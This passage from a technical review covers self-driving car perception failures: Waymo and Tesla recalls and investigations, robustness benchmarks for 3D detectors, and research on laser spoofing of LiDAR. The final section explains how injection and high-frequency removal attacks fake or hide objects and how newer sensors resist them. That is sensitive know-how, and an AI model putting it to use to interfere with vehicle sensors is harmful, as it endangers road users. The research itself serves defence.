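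Two other recalls concern cars that had recognised the hazard. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an unoccupied car that came to a flooded section of a 40-mile-per-hour road in April 2026, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Both are planning failures that better sensors would not have prevented. The update meant to fix the school-bus failure may not have worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the update in November 2026 because most of the recorded violations came after it.

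### Waymo's freeway pause

Waymo's longest-running problem in 2026 was construction zones on freeways. In April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a ramp closure and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving and made changes, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The company restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software in mid-June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

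Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, which suggests a detection or classification failure. It says the Bay Area cars may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a planning failure. The remedy addressed both possible causes.

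A construction zone is also hard for a 3D detector to report because it has no single bounding box. The software has to infer the zone from cones, signs and barriers. Even if the detector found every cone correctly, the rest of the system could still treat the lane behind them as open.

The June update did not solve the problem. Rivers counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, adds that the last three came just after another update on 6 November, and that cones marked the closed lanes. On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent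 hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

On 19 November Waymo filed a recall covering both generations of its system. Wilkins quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which involves failures in both recognition and planning. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. At the end of November it still had no final remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways.

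A second recall, filed the same day, followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo car was following the officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's account leaves unclear whether the software lost track of the officer or located the officer correctly but made the wrong driving decision. Waymo had already updated the fleet on 6 November.

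### Tesla: driving with cameras only

Tesla sells cars to private owners, who can use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to intervene. FSD relies only on cameras to detect what is ahead, so, like BEVFormer, it must work out distances from images.

Tesla announced in May 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出"雷达拯救我们"文件* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of reporting by the American outlet Electrek. The summary also mentions earlier reports that Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that chief executive Elon Musk overruled them.

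Strong sunlight can saturate a camera's pixels, leaving no detail for the network to use, and fog and dust reduce contrast. When Tesla began dropping radar, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software that warns the driver when camera visibility is too poor. Tuning this software to avoid constant false warnings also makes it more likely to miss a real problem.

NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's FSD since October 2024, when it knew of four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect conditions such as glare and airborne dust that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. From Tesla's answers, NHTSA also learned of additional crashes in similar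 conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the warning system did not detect the poor visibility, did not alert the driver in time, or both. The published summary does not give the same detail for each of the original nine crashes.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning system in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. There may have been more than nine, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data kept it from identifying such crashes consistently.

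In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which the agency decides whether to close an investigation or seek a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not they have had a problem (NHTSA, 2026).

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only detection. NHTSA also asks how far FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, how often its warning system is wrong, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla had until 12 August to answer.

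The investigation was apparently still open in early December 2026. The most recent account, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* by the Chinese car channel 试驾备忘录 (2026), is labelled as AI-generated from public information, so it is weak evidence on its own. It also reports that FSD V15, released in November 2026, changed how the car controls its speed in bad weather.

On 3 September 2026, after the investigation had begun, Tesla started commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs. These have no steering wheel or pedals, so they cannot fall back on warning a driver, which makes visibility problems more serious. The same day, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into how Tesla certified that the vehicle meets federal safety standards. That inquiry does not concern visibility.

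### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensors

Supporters of camera-only driving make three main arguments. The first is that cameras are cheap. The second is that using one kind of sensor avoids conflicts between different kinds. When a car's radar and cameras disagree, its software has to choose which to use, and Musk has argued that this ambiguity is the greater danger. The third is that a cheap sensor set can go into millions of cars, which then collect training data on rare situations. In a post that NHTSA quotes in its letter, Tesla says its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day. This total includes miles that people drove themselves.

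Supporters of combining several kinds of sensors argue that each kind fails in different conditions, so LiDAR or radar may still detect an object when glare or darkness makes a camera's images unusable.

Cost is now the weakest of the three arguments for cameras. 试驾备忘录 reports that an automotive LiDAR costs about 1,000 yuan in China and that cars selling for about 100,000 yuan, roughly 14,000 dollars, have begun to include one. A robotaxi company can also spread the price over many paid trips. Cost still matters to a manufacturer selling millions of private cars, but it isn't evidence of how safe either design is.

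The worry about conflicting sensors has some support. In Tempe, the first loss of tracking history came when the LiDAR took over from the radar and gave the object a different class. The expected interference between Uber's and Volvo's radars, another sensor conflict, contributed to the decision to turn off a working safety system. Beuck and colleagues also found that adding a camera made long-range LiDAR detection worse. But in Tempe every later change of class came from the LiDAR alone. The greater fault was the rule that threw away the object's history, and Uber could change that rule without removing a sensor. None of the Waymo recall reports described above lists a disagreement between sensors as a cause, although these reports are brief and might omit one.

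The crashes happened despite the size of Tesla's fleet. The fleet should be very good at finding unusual objects and situations, but NHTSA calls glare, fog and dust "relatively common during vehicle operation". More training examples can teach a network to make better use of a poor image or to recognise sooner that the image is poor, but they cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. Tesla has told investors that a technique it calls direct photon counting removes the effect of glare on its cameras. As of March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced it or which cars had it.

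The Tempe crash also provides the clearest evidence for using radar and LiDAR alongside cameras. The woman became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, whereas the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before and the LiDAR 5.2 seconds before. The extra three seconds or so would have been enough to stop the car if the software had used them properly. The difference may be smaller today, because a recording can look darker than the scene did to a person and a modern camera would probably do better.

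Having several sensors did not prevent the Tempe crash or Waymo's collisions with the pole, the gates and the chains. Extra sensors help when the problem is a missing measurement. Most of the Waymo failures that the company has explained occurred after sensing, when the software had to judge what an object was, what it would do or how to respond. In the Tesla crashes, by contrast, the measurement itself was poor. Radar might have helped in some of them, especially where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead, but no published test has repeated those crashes with radar added. LiDAR is less certain to help in fog and dust, which also scatter laser pulses. According to 快科技, Musk once conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said that no good enough radar was available.

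This evidence most strongly supports adding a second kind of sensor for poor visibility, particularly in cars without a driver. Support for the general claim that more sensors make a car safer is much weaker. The number of incidents can't settle the matter. NHTSA's nine Tesla crashes come from a group of over three million cars whose drivers prevent an unknown number of other crashes, while Waymo's 16 collisions with gates and chains come from a small fleet with nobody at the wheel.

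### What crash rates can show

Waymo publishes its own comparisons between its cars and human drivers. Rivers cites the company's 2026 figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes, and Claims Journal reports Waymo's statement that its technology drastically reduces crashes that cause injuries.

Such comparisons cover the service as a whole, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the sensors. A Waymo car differs from a human driver in many other ways, including its maps, its planner and its remote support staff, and it is never drunk or tired. Waymo's operating rules can also change the crash rate, even when the sensors stay the same. After the flood in April 2026, Waymo kept its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, and since November it has kept them off freeways.

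A direct comparison between Waymo and Tesla would have the same problem. In addition, FSD (Supervised) drives with a person who can correct its mistakes, so its crash rate measures the system and the driver together. The two fleets also cover different roads in different weather. Isolating the effect of the sensors would require testing the same car and software design on the same routes, with one kind of sensor added or removed. Researchers can do this with recorded data, as in the tests with bad weather and lost sensors discussed in the next section, but neither company has published such a comparison for its vehicles on the road.

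Crash rates also leave out dangerous mistakes that don't lead to a crash. The cars that entered closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026 hit nobody, so those incidents did not count in the crash figures, although California considered them serious enough for a ban.

### Has anyone attacked a car in traffic?

No regulator or manufacturer appears to have confirmed a spoofing or adversarial-object attack on the sensors of a deployed self-driving car on public roads. None of the investigations and recalls above attributes an incident to such an attack. In two of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that the NTSB lists for Uber's test cars, a passer-by vandalised a stopped car, but the agency describes no interference with the sensors' measurements.

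The absence of confirmed cases is limited evidence that such attacks are rare. Recall reports deal with vehicle defects, and several of Waymo's list the cause only as "NR", for "not reported". An attack could also be hard to recognise afterwards. Uber's system recorded no sensor failure in Tempe, where the sensors were working, but a spoofed sensor might also record no failure because it would have accepted the false signal as a normal measurement. To tell the difference, investigators would need the raw sensor data from the moments before the crash and a reason to look for an attack.

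## Tests with bad weather, lost sensors and misalignment

Researchers can use recorded drives to test one sensor fault at a time. They take a labelled dataset, damage the sensor data in a controlled way and measure how far a detector's score falls. They call each kind of damage a corruption.

### How the benchmarks damage the data

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) defines 27 corruptions, each at five severity levels, and applies them to KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset to make KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. KITTI-C has only 24 of the corruptions, partly because KITTI lacks some of the necessary data. Researchers still test new detectors on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, as in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026). *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang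 and colleagues, 2024) applies ten corruptions to nuScenes at three severity levels.

The weather simulations for LiDAR are based on the physics of the sensor. Fog weakens a laser pulse and scatters some of its light back from the droplets, so the fog simulation weakens distant returns and adds scattered ones. A separate program adds haze to the camera images. MultiCorrupt reduces visibility in fog to 300, 150 or 50 metres. Its snow simulation treats the flakes as opaque spheres and calculates how a wet road reflects laser light. For glare, Dong and colleagues add large random errors to LiDAR points in the direction of the sun and draw a bright sun into the image.

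Sensor faults are simpler to simulate. MultiCorrupt keeps only 16, 8 or 4 of the LiDAR's 32 beams, and it drops camera images with a probability of 20, 40 or 60 per cent. Both benchmarks simulate delays by repeating old frames, so the camera and LiDAR data no longer show the same moment. They simulate misalignment by adding errors to the calibration between the sensors.

Dong and colleagues average a detector's AP over all corruptions and severities and call the result AP_cor. The relative corruption error (RCE) is the share of the original score that the detector loses:

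RCE = (AP_clean − AP_cor) / AP_clean

On nuScenes-C, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.45 to 61.03 per cent, which gives an RCE of 7.42/68.45, or 10.8 per cent. MultiCorrupt instead divides the score on corrupted data by the score on clean data and calls the result resistance ability, so a value of 1 means no loss.

A detector can have a good RCE and still perform poorly. PointPillars has a slightly better RCE than CenterPoint, 15.4 per cent against 16.0, but CenterPoint scores more than twice as high on damaged data.

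### Camera, LiDAR and fused detectors compared

The table gives the mAP (in per cent) of three detectors on nuScenes-C, averaged over the five severity levels. A dash means the corruption does not apply.

| Corruption | BEVFormer (camera) | CenterPoint (LiDAR) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 66.1 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
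| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 |
| Gaussian noise in camera images | 15.0 | – | 64.4 |
| Narrowed LiDAR field of view | – | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Faulty LiDAR motion correction | – | 11.0 | 27.6 |
| Camera and LiDAR out of step | – | – | 49.0 |

BEVFusion scores highest in every row. It handles camera faults especially well, and camera noise that lowers BEVFormer's score by almost two-thirds lowers BEVFusion's by only 4 points. BEVFusion is much less robust to faulty LiDAR data. A LiDAR needs a fraction of a second to complete a scan, so the software has to correct the points for the car's own movement, and errors in that correction cut BEVFusion's score by more than half. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports the same pattern, with every tested model losing more from LiDAR corruption than from camera corruption.

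Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, reviewed results on both benchmarks and concluded that fused detectors are more robust than single-sensor ones. The KITTI-C results support this less than those from nuScenes-C. In simulated fog, the AP for cars fell from 84.4 to 79.5 per cent for PV-RCNN, which uses only LiDAR, but from 85.9 to 44.6 per cent for Focals Conv, which also uses a camera. PV-RCNN also scored higher in snow and rain. Dong and colleagues explain that when weather degrades the data from both sensors, a fused detector is affected by both. They suspect that detectors handle bad weather better on nuScenes-C because its training data already contains some.

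MultiCorrupt helps to explain why some fused detectors are more robust than others. Of the five it tested, CMT was the most robust, keeping 86.5 per cent of its NDS on average, and DeepInteraction was the least, keeping 79.5 per cent. CMT keeps the features of the two sensors separate for longer, and its training included examples with one sensor missing. DeepInteraction mixes the features early and gives them equal importance, so noise from either sensor spreads. BEVFusion kept 83.0 per cent on average, with 97.4 per cent when camera images were missing but only 67.6 per cent when LiDAR beams were missing.

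### Does simulated weather match real weather?

Dong and colleagues compared their simulated rain with the rainy recordings in nuScenes and found the results largely consistent. BEVFusion had a similar mAP in both, with 68.7 per cent in real rain and 66.1 in simulated rain. But BEVFormer scored 44.0 in real rain, slightly more than in sunny weather, and only 25.0 in simulated rain. The simulated rain is therefore much harder for cameras than the rain in those recordings.

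Simulating darkness produces the opposite error. BEVFusion scored 67.5 per cent on daytime recordings and 39.5 at night. CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR, also dropped, from 56.7 to 31.0, although LiDAR does not need daylight. The night recordings must differ in other ways, perhaps in which objects appear and how often. Simulated darkness changes only the images, so it does not affect CenterPoint's score and cannot reproduce this drop.

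Simulations of the same weather can also differ. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) also took its weather settings from nuScenes-C, but its snow adds false LiDAR points. BEVFusion averaged 28.8 per cent in this snow, compared with 62.8 per cent in the original tests, and scored 0.5 per cent at the highest severity. These scores are useful for comparing detectors within one study, but they don't predict how well a car will detect objects in a real snowstorm.

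### When the LiDAR fails completely

Ordinary fusion fails most clearly when one sensor delivers nothing. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 to 56.2 per cent without its cameras and to 0.0 without its LiDAR. In the test without LiDAR, the six cameras still worked, and a camera-only detector, DETR3D, scored 34.3 per cent on the same data. BEVFusion received usable images but had not been trained to detect objects from them without LiDAR features. When it joins an empty LiDAR map to the camera features, its later layers receive a combination unlike any in training.

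Partial loss of LiDAR data is less severe. With four of the 32 beams left, BEVFusion scored 41.2 per cent and CenterPoint 19.7, so the cameras made up for much of the missing detail. With the LiDAR's view limited to 120 degrees, BEVFusion scored 20.2 per cent and CenterPoint 13.2.

One possible remedy is to remove a sensor at random during training, so that the detector cannot depend on always having both. Zhang and colleagues trained BEVFusion with both sensors in half of the examples, only cameras in a quarter and only LiDAR in the last quarter. The detector then scored 12.1 per cent without LiDAR, but its score on clean data fell by almost 11 points, and its score without cameras also fell.

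Their own method, Grace-BEV, uses the same random removal but trains in stages. First, the camera branch learns to detect objects on its own. The researchers then freeze the camera and LiDAR branches and train a router and a fusion module, which adjust how much the detector uses each source. Finally, they train everything together at a low learning rate. The method avoids the loss on clean data and adds only 0.05 milliseconds of computing time. The table shows mAP in per cent from their tests.

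| Detector | Both sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion, random removal only | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
| MoME | 70.3 | 40.6 | 61.4 |

The order of training matters greatly. Without the camera-only stage, the same design scored 23.4 per cent on clean data and 2.1 per cent without LiDAR. Which sensor is removed during training also matters. A version never trained without LiDAR scored 5.2 per cent when the LiDAR failed.

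*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced MoME, which separates the sensors further. It has three decoders, one for camera features, one for LiDAR features and one for both. For each possible object, a router examines the features near that position and picks a decoder. The camera decoder can therefore handle a car in the LiDAR's blind spot while the rest of the scene uses both sensors. Park and colleagues report gains over CMT of 4.2 points without LiDAR and 1.9 without cameras. In later tests by Zhang and colleagues, the gains were 2.8 and 0.4. *SARFusion* (2026) also chooses a source for each object, and combines this choice with an estimate for the whole scene, because fog affects everything in view while distance and obstruction affect only some objects.

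These methods prevent a collapse, but they cannot replace the missing measurements. Without LiDAR, Grace-BEV scores 32.8 per cent, which is less than half its normal score and almost exactly what its camera branch scores as a separate detector. Complete loss of a sensor is also the easiest failure to recognise, because the input is empty, whereas a dirty or fogged sensor continues to send data, some of it still useful.

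### Judging each sensor's reliability in real weather

The K-Radar dataset contains camera, LiDAR and radar recordings from real fog, rain, sleet and snow. Its 4D radar measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. Shi and colleagues rate radar as excellent in bad weather, LiDAR as fair and cameras as poor, so radar should help most in these conditions. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) tests the effect of adding a camera to L4DR, a detector that combines LiDAR and radar.

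The recordings were sorted by how much snow, rain or fog obscured the camera image. The table gives the AP for sedans, with box overlap measured in bird's-eye view.

| Detector | Clear image | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| With camera, ordinary fusion | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| With camera, RAF | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |

With ordinary fusion, adding camera images improves detection when they are clear but worsens it when they are obscured. The loss was greater with a different LiDAR and radar detector, where adding fully obscured images lowered the score from 38.8 to 25.4 per cent.

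RAF gives each part of the image a reliability value between 0 and 1 and weakens the features of unreliable parts before they reach the ground grid. Labelling every pixel is difficult, so the researchers labelled whole images as clean, mixed or noisy. From the clean and noisy images, the network learned how closely camera features should match the LiDAR and radar features at the same place. The degree of matching then served as a training target for the reliability values. Without this extra supervision, when the network learned the values from detection errors alone, overall AP fell from 78.6 to 76.4 per cent.

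Over all conditions, RAF reached an AP of 82.0 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for LiDAR and radar. On clear images, its AP was about one point lower than that of ordinary fusion. Speed dropped from 5.4 to 4.2 frames per second, almost entirely because of the added camera branch.

LiDAR is still useful alongside radar, even though radar resists bad weather. Adding LiDAR to CRN, a camera and radar detector, raised its AP from 41.5 to 66.4 per cent overall, but only from 40.4 to 49.1 per cent in heavy snow.

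Real recordings also have limits. L4DR scored 89.7 per cent in fog and 76.8 per cent in normal weather, probably because the foggy drives contained easier traffic. The tests also cover only sedans in a strip 12.8 metres wide, up to 72 metres ahead. RAF assesses only the camera, so it cannot compensate for a LiDAR or radar that snow has degraded.

More training data from bad weather does not automatically solve the problem either. *AW-MoE* (2026) found that training one network on a mixture of weather conditions gave unstable results, because improvements for one condition worked against another. Dong and colleagues tried several general methods of varying the training data, such as mixing parts of different scans or images, but these methods hardly helped.

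### Half a degree of misalignment

The effect of a calibration error grows with distance. For an angular error θ, the sideways shift s at distance d is

s = d × tan θ

An alignment error of 0.5 degrees shifts LiDAR points relative to the camera image by 50 × tan 0.5°, or 44 centimetres, at a distance of 50 metres. For a pedestrian about 60 centimetres wide, a point from the middle of the body can therefore match a pixel 14 centimetres outside the person, and only about a quarter of the pedestrian's width still matches the right part of the image. The same shift is about a quarter of the width of a 1.8-metre-wide car, so most of the points still land on the car. At 10 metres the shift is only 9 centimetres.

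Such errors are realistic. *MambaFusion* (2026) cites studies in which the calibration of vehicles in use drifted by 0.5 to 2 degrees, and lists heat, vibration and stress on the mounts as causes. An error of two degrees would shift a point 50 metres away by 1.75 metres. Dong and colleagues mention that the team behind ONCE, another driving dataset, had to recalibrate its sensors almost every day.

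Misalignment halved the AP of Focals Conv on KITTI-C, from 85.9 to 43.0 per cent, but BEVFusion lost less than a tenth of a point on nuScenes-C. Part of the difference may come from scoring, since a detected box must closely overlap the true one to count as correct in KITTI, while some boxes up to 4 metres away count in nuScenes. The detectors' designs may also matter, because Focals Conv attaches image features to individual LiDAR points, while BEVFusion combines neighbouring squares of the ground grid and can tolerate a small shift.

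But in MultiCorrupt, which also uses nuScenes, BEVFusion kept only 70.5 per cent of its NDS when part of the data had alignment errors of 1 to 3 degrees. This is a bigger loss than Zhang and colleagues measured when they removed all six cameras. The reason may be that wrongly placed camera features harm detection more than missing ones. Alternatively, the test may also move the LiDAR points away from the objects' labelled positions, which would lower any detector's score.

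Timing errors have a similar effect on moving objects. If one sensor's data is a tenth of a second old, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour has moved 1.4 metres since the measurement.

### Correcting the alignment while driving

One approach recalibrates the sensors during the drive by matching objects or edges between the image and the point cloud, then passes the corrected values to the detector. A wrong correction can make a good calibration worse, so *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) tests a safeguard meant to block harmful corrections when the method's confidence is unreliable. The test covers only simulated drift and leaves out timing errors.

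Other methods adjust the detector instead of the calibration. During training, RAF compares each LiDAR or radar feature with a 5 by 5 window of positions in the image features and keeps the best match. This raised AP by 1.8 points. A 7 by 7 window removed the gain because it allowed matches with the wrong object.

*NCGR* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for calibration errors in BEVFormer, which has no LiDAR data to compare with its camera images. The network learns to shift the places in the image from which BEVFormer takes features for each ground square. In a test with changing calibration errors in five cameras, NCGR reached an NDS of 39.7 per cent and BEVFormer 28.0, while accuracy with correct calibration stayed about the same. The simulation changes only the recorded calibration, not the images, so the value that controls the strength of the correction, which comes from the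 images, cannot measure the size of the error. Pan and colleagues describe this value as a setting shaped by the errors in training, so it is uncertain how the method would handle errors of another size.

### Objects outside the training classes

None of these benchmarks tests how a detector handles unfamiliar objects, such as an overturned trailer or a horse on the road. KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and MultiCorrupt keep the classes of the original datasets, and the MoME, Grace-BEV and RAF tests have the same limitation. A detector with a fixed list of classes has no correct label for an unfamiliar object, so it may misclassify the object, give it low confidence or miss it. Some researchers have collected road anomalies, but Dong and colleagues point out that these collections consist of 2D images and cover few situations.

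The closest available test of how detectors handle unfamiliar objects distorts known ones. Dong and colleagues skewed the shape of each object in both the point cloud and the image. On nuScenes-C, this lowered BEVFusion's mAP from 68.5 to 60.7 per cent, CenterPoint's from 59.3 to 49.6 and BEVFormer's from 41.7 to 24.7. On KITTI-C, the AP for cars fell to 47.7 per cent for PV-RCNN and 45.8 for Focals Conv, which also uses a camera, so the camera gave no protection there. A skewed car still has wheels and windows, so an unfamiliar object would probably be harder to detect.

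An occupancy grid like the one STELLAR produces could help with such objects, but mAP calculated over known classes does not measure this benefit.

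## Laser attacks on LiDAR: nine sensors and a moving car

Many LiDARs cannot reliably distinguish their own pulses from someone else's. An attacker can therefore change the point cloud, before any detector processes it, by sending laser pulses into the sensor. Researchers divide such spoofing into injection, which adds false points so that the detector finds an object that isn't there, and removal, which moves the points on a real object to hide it.

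### How a false pulse moves a point

Suppose a LiDAR fires at a wall 30 metres away. The real echo arrives after 200 nanoseconds. If a stronger false pulse arrives after only 100 nanoseconds, the sensor usually records it instead and places the wall 15 metres away. The sensor takes the point's direction from its own beam, so the false pulse changes only the point's distance along that beam. If the beam points at open sky, which returns no echo, a false pulse adds a new point.

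To fake a recognisable car, an attacker must place many points, each at the right distance and in the right direction. This requires synchronisation, which means knowing where the beam is pointing at every moment and timing each pulse to match the sensor's own firing. An error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres, enough to ruin the car's outline. The attacker therefore needs detailed knowledge of the sensor's scan pattern, which makes this a white-box attack. A simpler method, demonstrated in 2015, sends the LiDAR's own pulses back to it. It needs no synchronisation, but the fake object can never appear closer than the attacker.

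Removal is less demanding because the points can go anywhere except the object's surface. One synchronised method moves them so close to the sensor that it discards them, since most LiDARs ignore returns from below a minimum distance. Another method, high-frequency removal, sends so many pulses that at least one arrives during every measurement in the affected area. The points scatter to random distances and the object's shape disappears. The attacker doesn't need to know the scan pattern, which makes this a black-box attack on the sensor. (Mirrors can also add or conceal objects without any laser, as *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) demonstrates.)

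### Nine LiDARs instead of one

Until 2023, nearly all spoofing experiments used the same sensor, the 16-beam Velodyne VLP-16. They also assumed that an attacker could inject any shape chosen in advance, although nobody had measured how precisely this could be done. The number of false points grew from about 10 in 2017 to about 200 in 2020. A real car close ahead returns about 2,000, so these attacks depended on detectors that accept a sparse group of points as a vehicle.

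In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested these assumptions more widely, on nine LiDAR models introduced between 2016 and 2021. On the VLP-16, they injected more than 6,000 false points across more than 80 degrees horizontally, and could form the shapes of a car, a person and written text. Individual points were off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. With this many points, an attacker can copy a nearby car almost completely and no longer has to exploit a weakness in the detector.

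The table gives their measurements for seven of the nine models. The removal figures are for high-frequency removal.

| LiDAR | Feature that hinders spoofing | False points injected | Real points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| RoboSense Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | 4,108 |
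| Intel L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 | about 206,000 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 28 | 28 |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |

The attack could arrange false points in a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. The VLP-32c fires two lasers at a time and a false pulse reaches both receivers, so false points always appear in pairs at the same distance. The attack could not synchronise with any of the five newer models. The Horizon received more than 19,000 false points, but at random distances. The attack laser didn't match the OS1-32's wavelength, so the low figures for that sensor are not evidence of good protection.

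### What the newer sensors prevented

Manufacturers introduced timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, not to stop attackers. Timing randomisation varies the interval between laser firings unpredictably, so an attacker cannot know when to send a false pulse. On the Horizon, the resulting error in a false point's distance can reach 45 metres. With pulse fingerprinting, the sensor marks its pulses and rejects returns without the right mark. The XT32 appears to send pulses in pairs and use the gap within each pair as the mark.

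To find out how much these features help a detector, Sato and colleagues simulated the measured effects in driving scenes based on KITTI. They placed a fabricated car between 0 and 14 metres ahead and counted the attack as successful if any detected box overlapped it at all. Some of the five detectors group points into blocks or pillars, one works on individual points, and one combines both approaches. The attack succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of cases without randomisation, depending on the detector. The average fell to between 16 and 34 per cent with the randomisation of the five sensors they had measured.

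However, the benefit depended heavily on the training data. Across five versions of PointPillars, each trained on a different dataset, timing randomisation reduced the average attack success rate to 10 per cent for the version from Baidu's Apollo driving software, 16 per cent for the one trained on Waymo data and 30 per cent for KITTI. The rate was still 90 per cent for the version trained on data from the ride-hailing company Lyft and stayed at 100 per cent for nuScenes. These last two versions could detect a car from as few as 10 points, so even a badly scattered group of false points was enough to fool them. The same sensitivity made them better at finding a real car after most of its points had disappeared.

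Pulse fingerprinting, by contrast, protects better against removal than against injection. About 100 false points still matched the XT32's fingerprint by chance. In the simulation, 100 points were usually enough to fabricate a car, so fingerprinting lowered the success of injection by only 3 per cent on average. But displacing about 100 points rarely conceals a car that returns far more, and the success of removal fell by 63 per cent compared with the VLP-16, whereas timing randomisation of the kind used on the Helios reduced it by 35 per cent.

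A more complex fingerprint would let fewer false pulses through, but it needs more pulses per measurement. Eye-safety rules limit the total power, so each of N pulses can have only 1/N of it. Because the returning signal falls with the square of the distance, the range shrinks by a factor of about √N. Using four pulses instead of one would halve the LiDAR's detection range. Timing randomisation doesn't shorten the range, and Sato and colleagues recommend that manufacturers make it as strong as possible.

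They also tested removal with complete driving software. In a simulator, a car running Apollo 7.0 approached a stationary saloon car at 40 kilometres per hour. With the effects measured on the VLP-16, VLP-32c and Helios, the car crashed in all ten trials whenever the attack began 18 metres or more from the saloon car. When the attack began at 10 metres, it crashed in only one of 30 trials, presumably because it was already braking. With the XT32's fingerprinting, the car never crashed, even though removal still concealed the target in up to 32 per cent of cases when the detector was tested alone. The tracker probably kept following the target when the detector missed it.

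In a physical test, high-frequency removal hid five real vehicles from Apollo's version of PointPillars for more than 10 seconds, or 100 consecutive scans. The nine-sensor study did not involve a moving target, and neither did most earlier work. The few earlier tests with moving targets reached at most 5 kilometres per hour.

### A car at 60 kilometres per hour

Aiming at a moving sensor is much harder than aiming at one on a tripod, because at 100 metres an error of one degree misses by about 1.7 metres. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented an automatic system that follows a LiDAR from up to 110 metres away, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They tested it on a private road against a car moving at six speeds from 10 to 60 kilometres per hour, with four runs at each speed. A person drove the car throughout, so detection errors could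 not affect its movement.

The attack was meant to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The success rate in this test is the share of measurements in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The researchers used high-frequency removal against the first sensor, the Livox Horizon, which ran with its manufacturer's detector. The second sensor was the Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting and ran with Apollo's PointPillars. To overcome the fingerprinting, the researchers developed an adaptive version of the attack that concentrates its pulses on the moments when the sensor scans the object. This version requires rough knowledge of the scan timing, so it falls between white-box and black-box.

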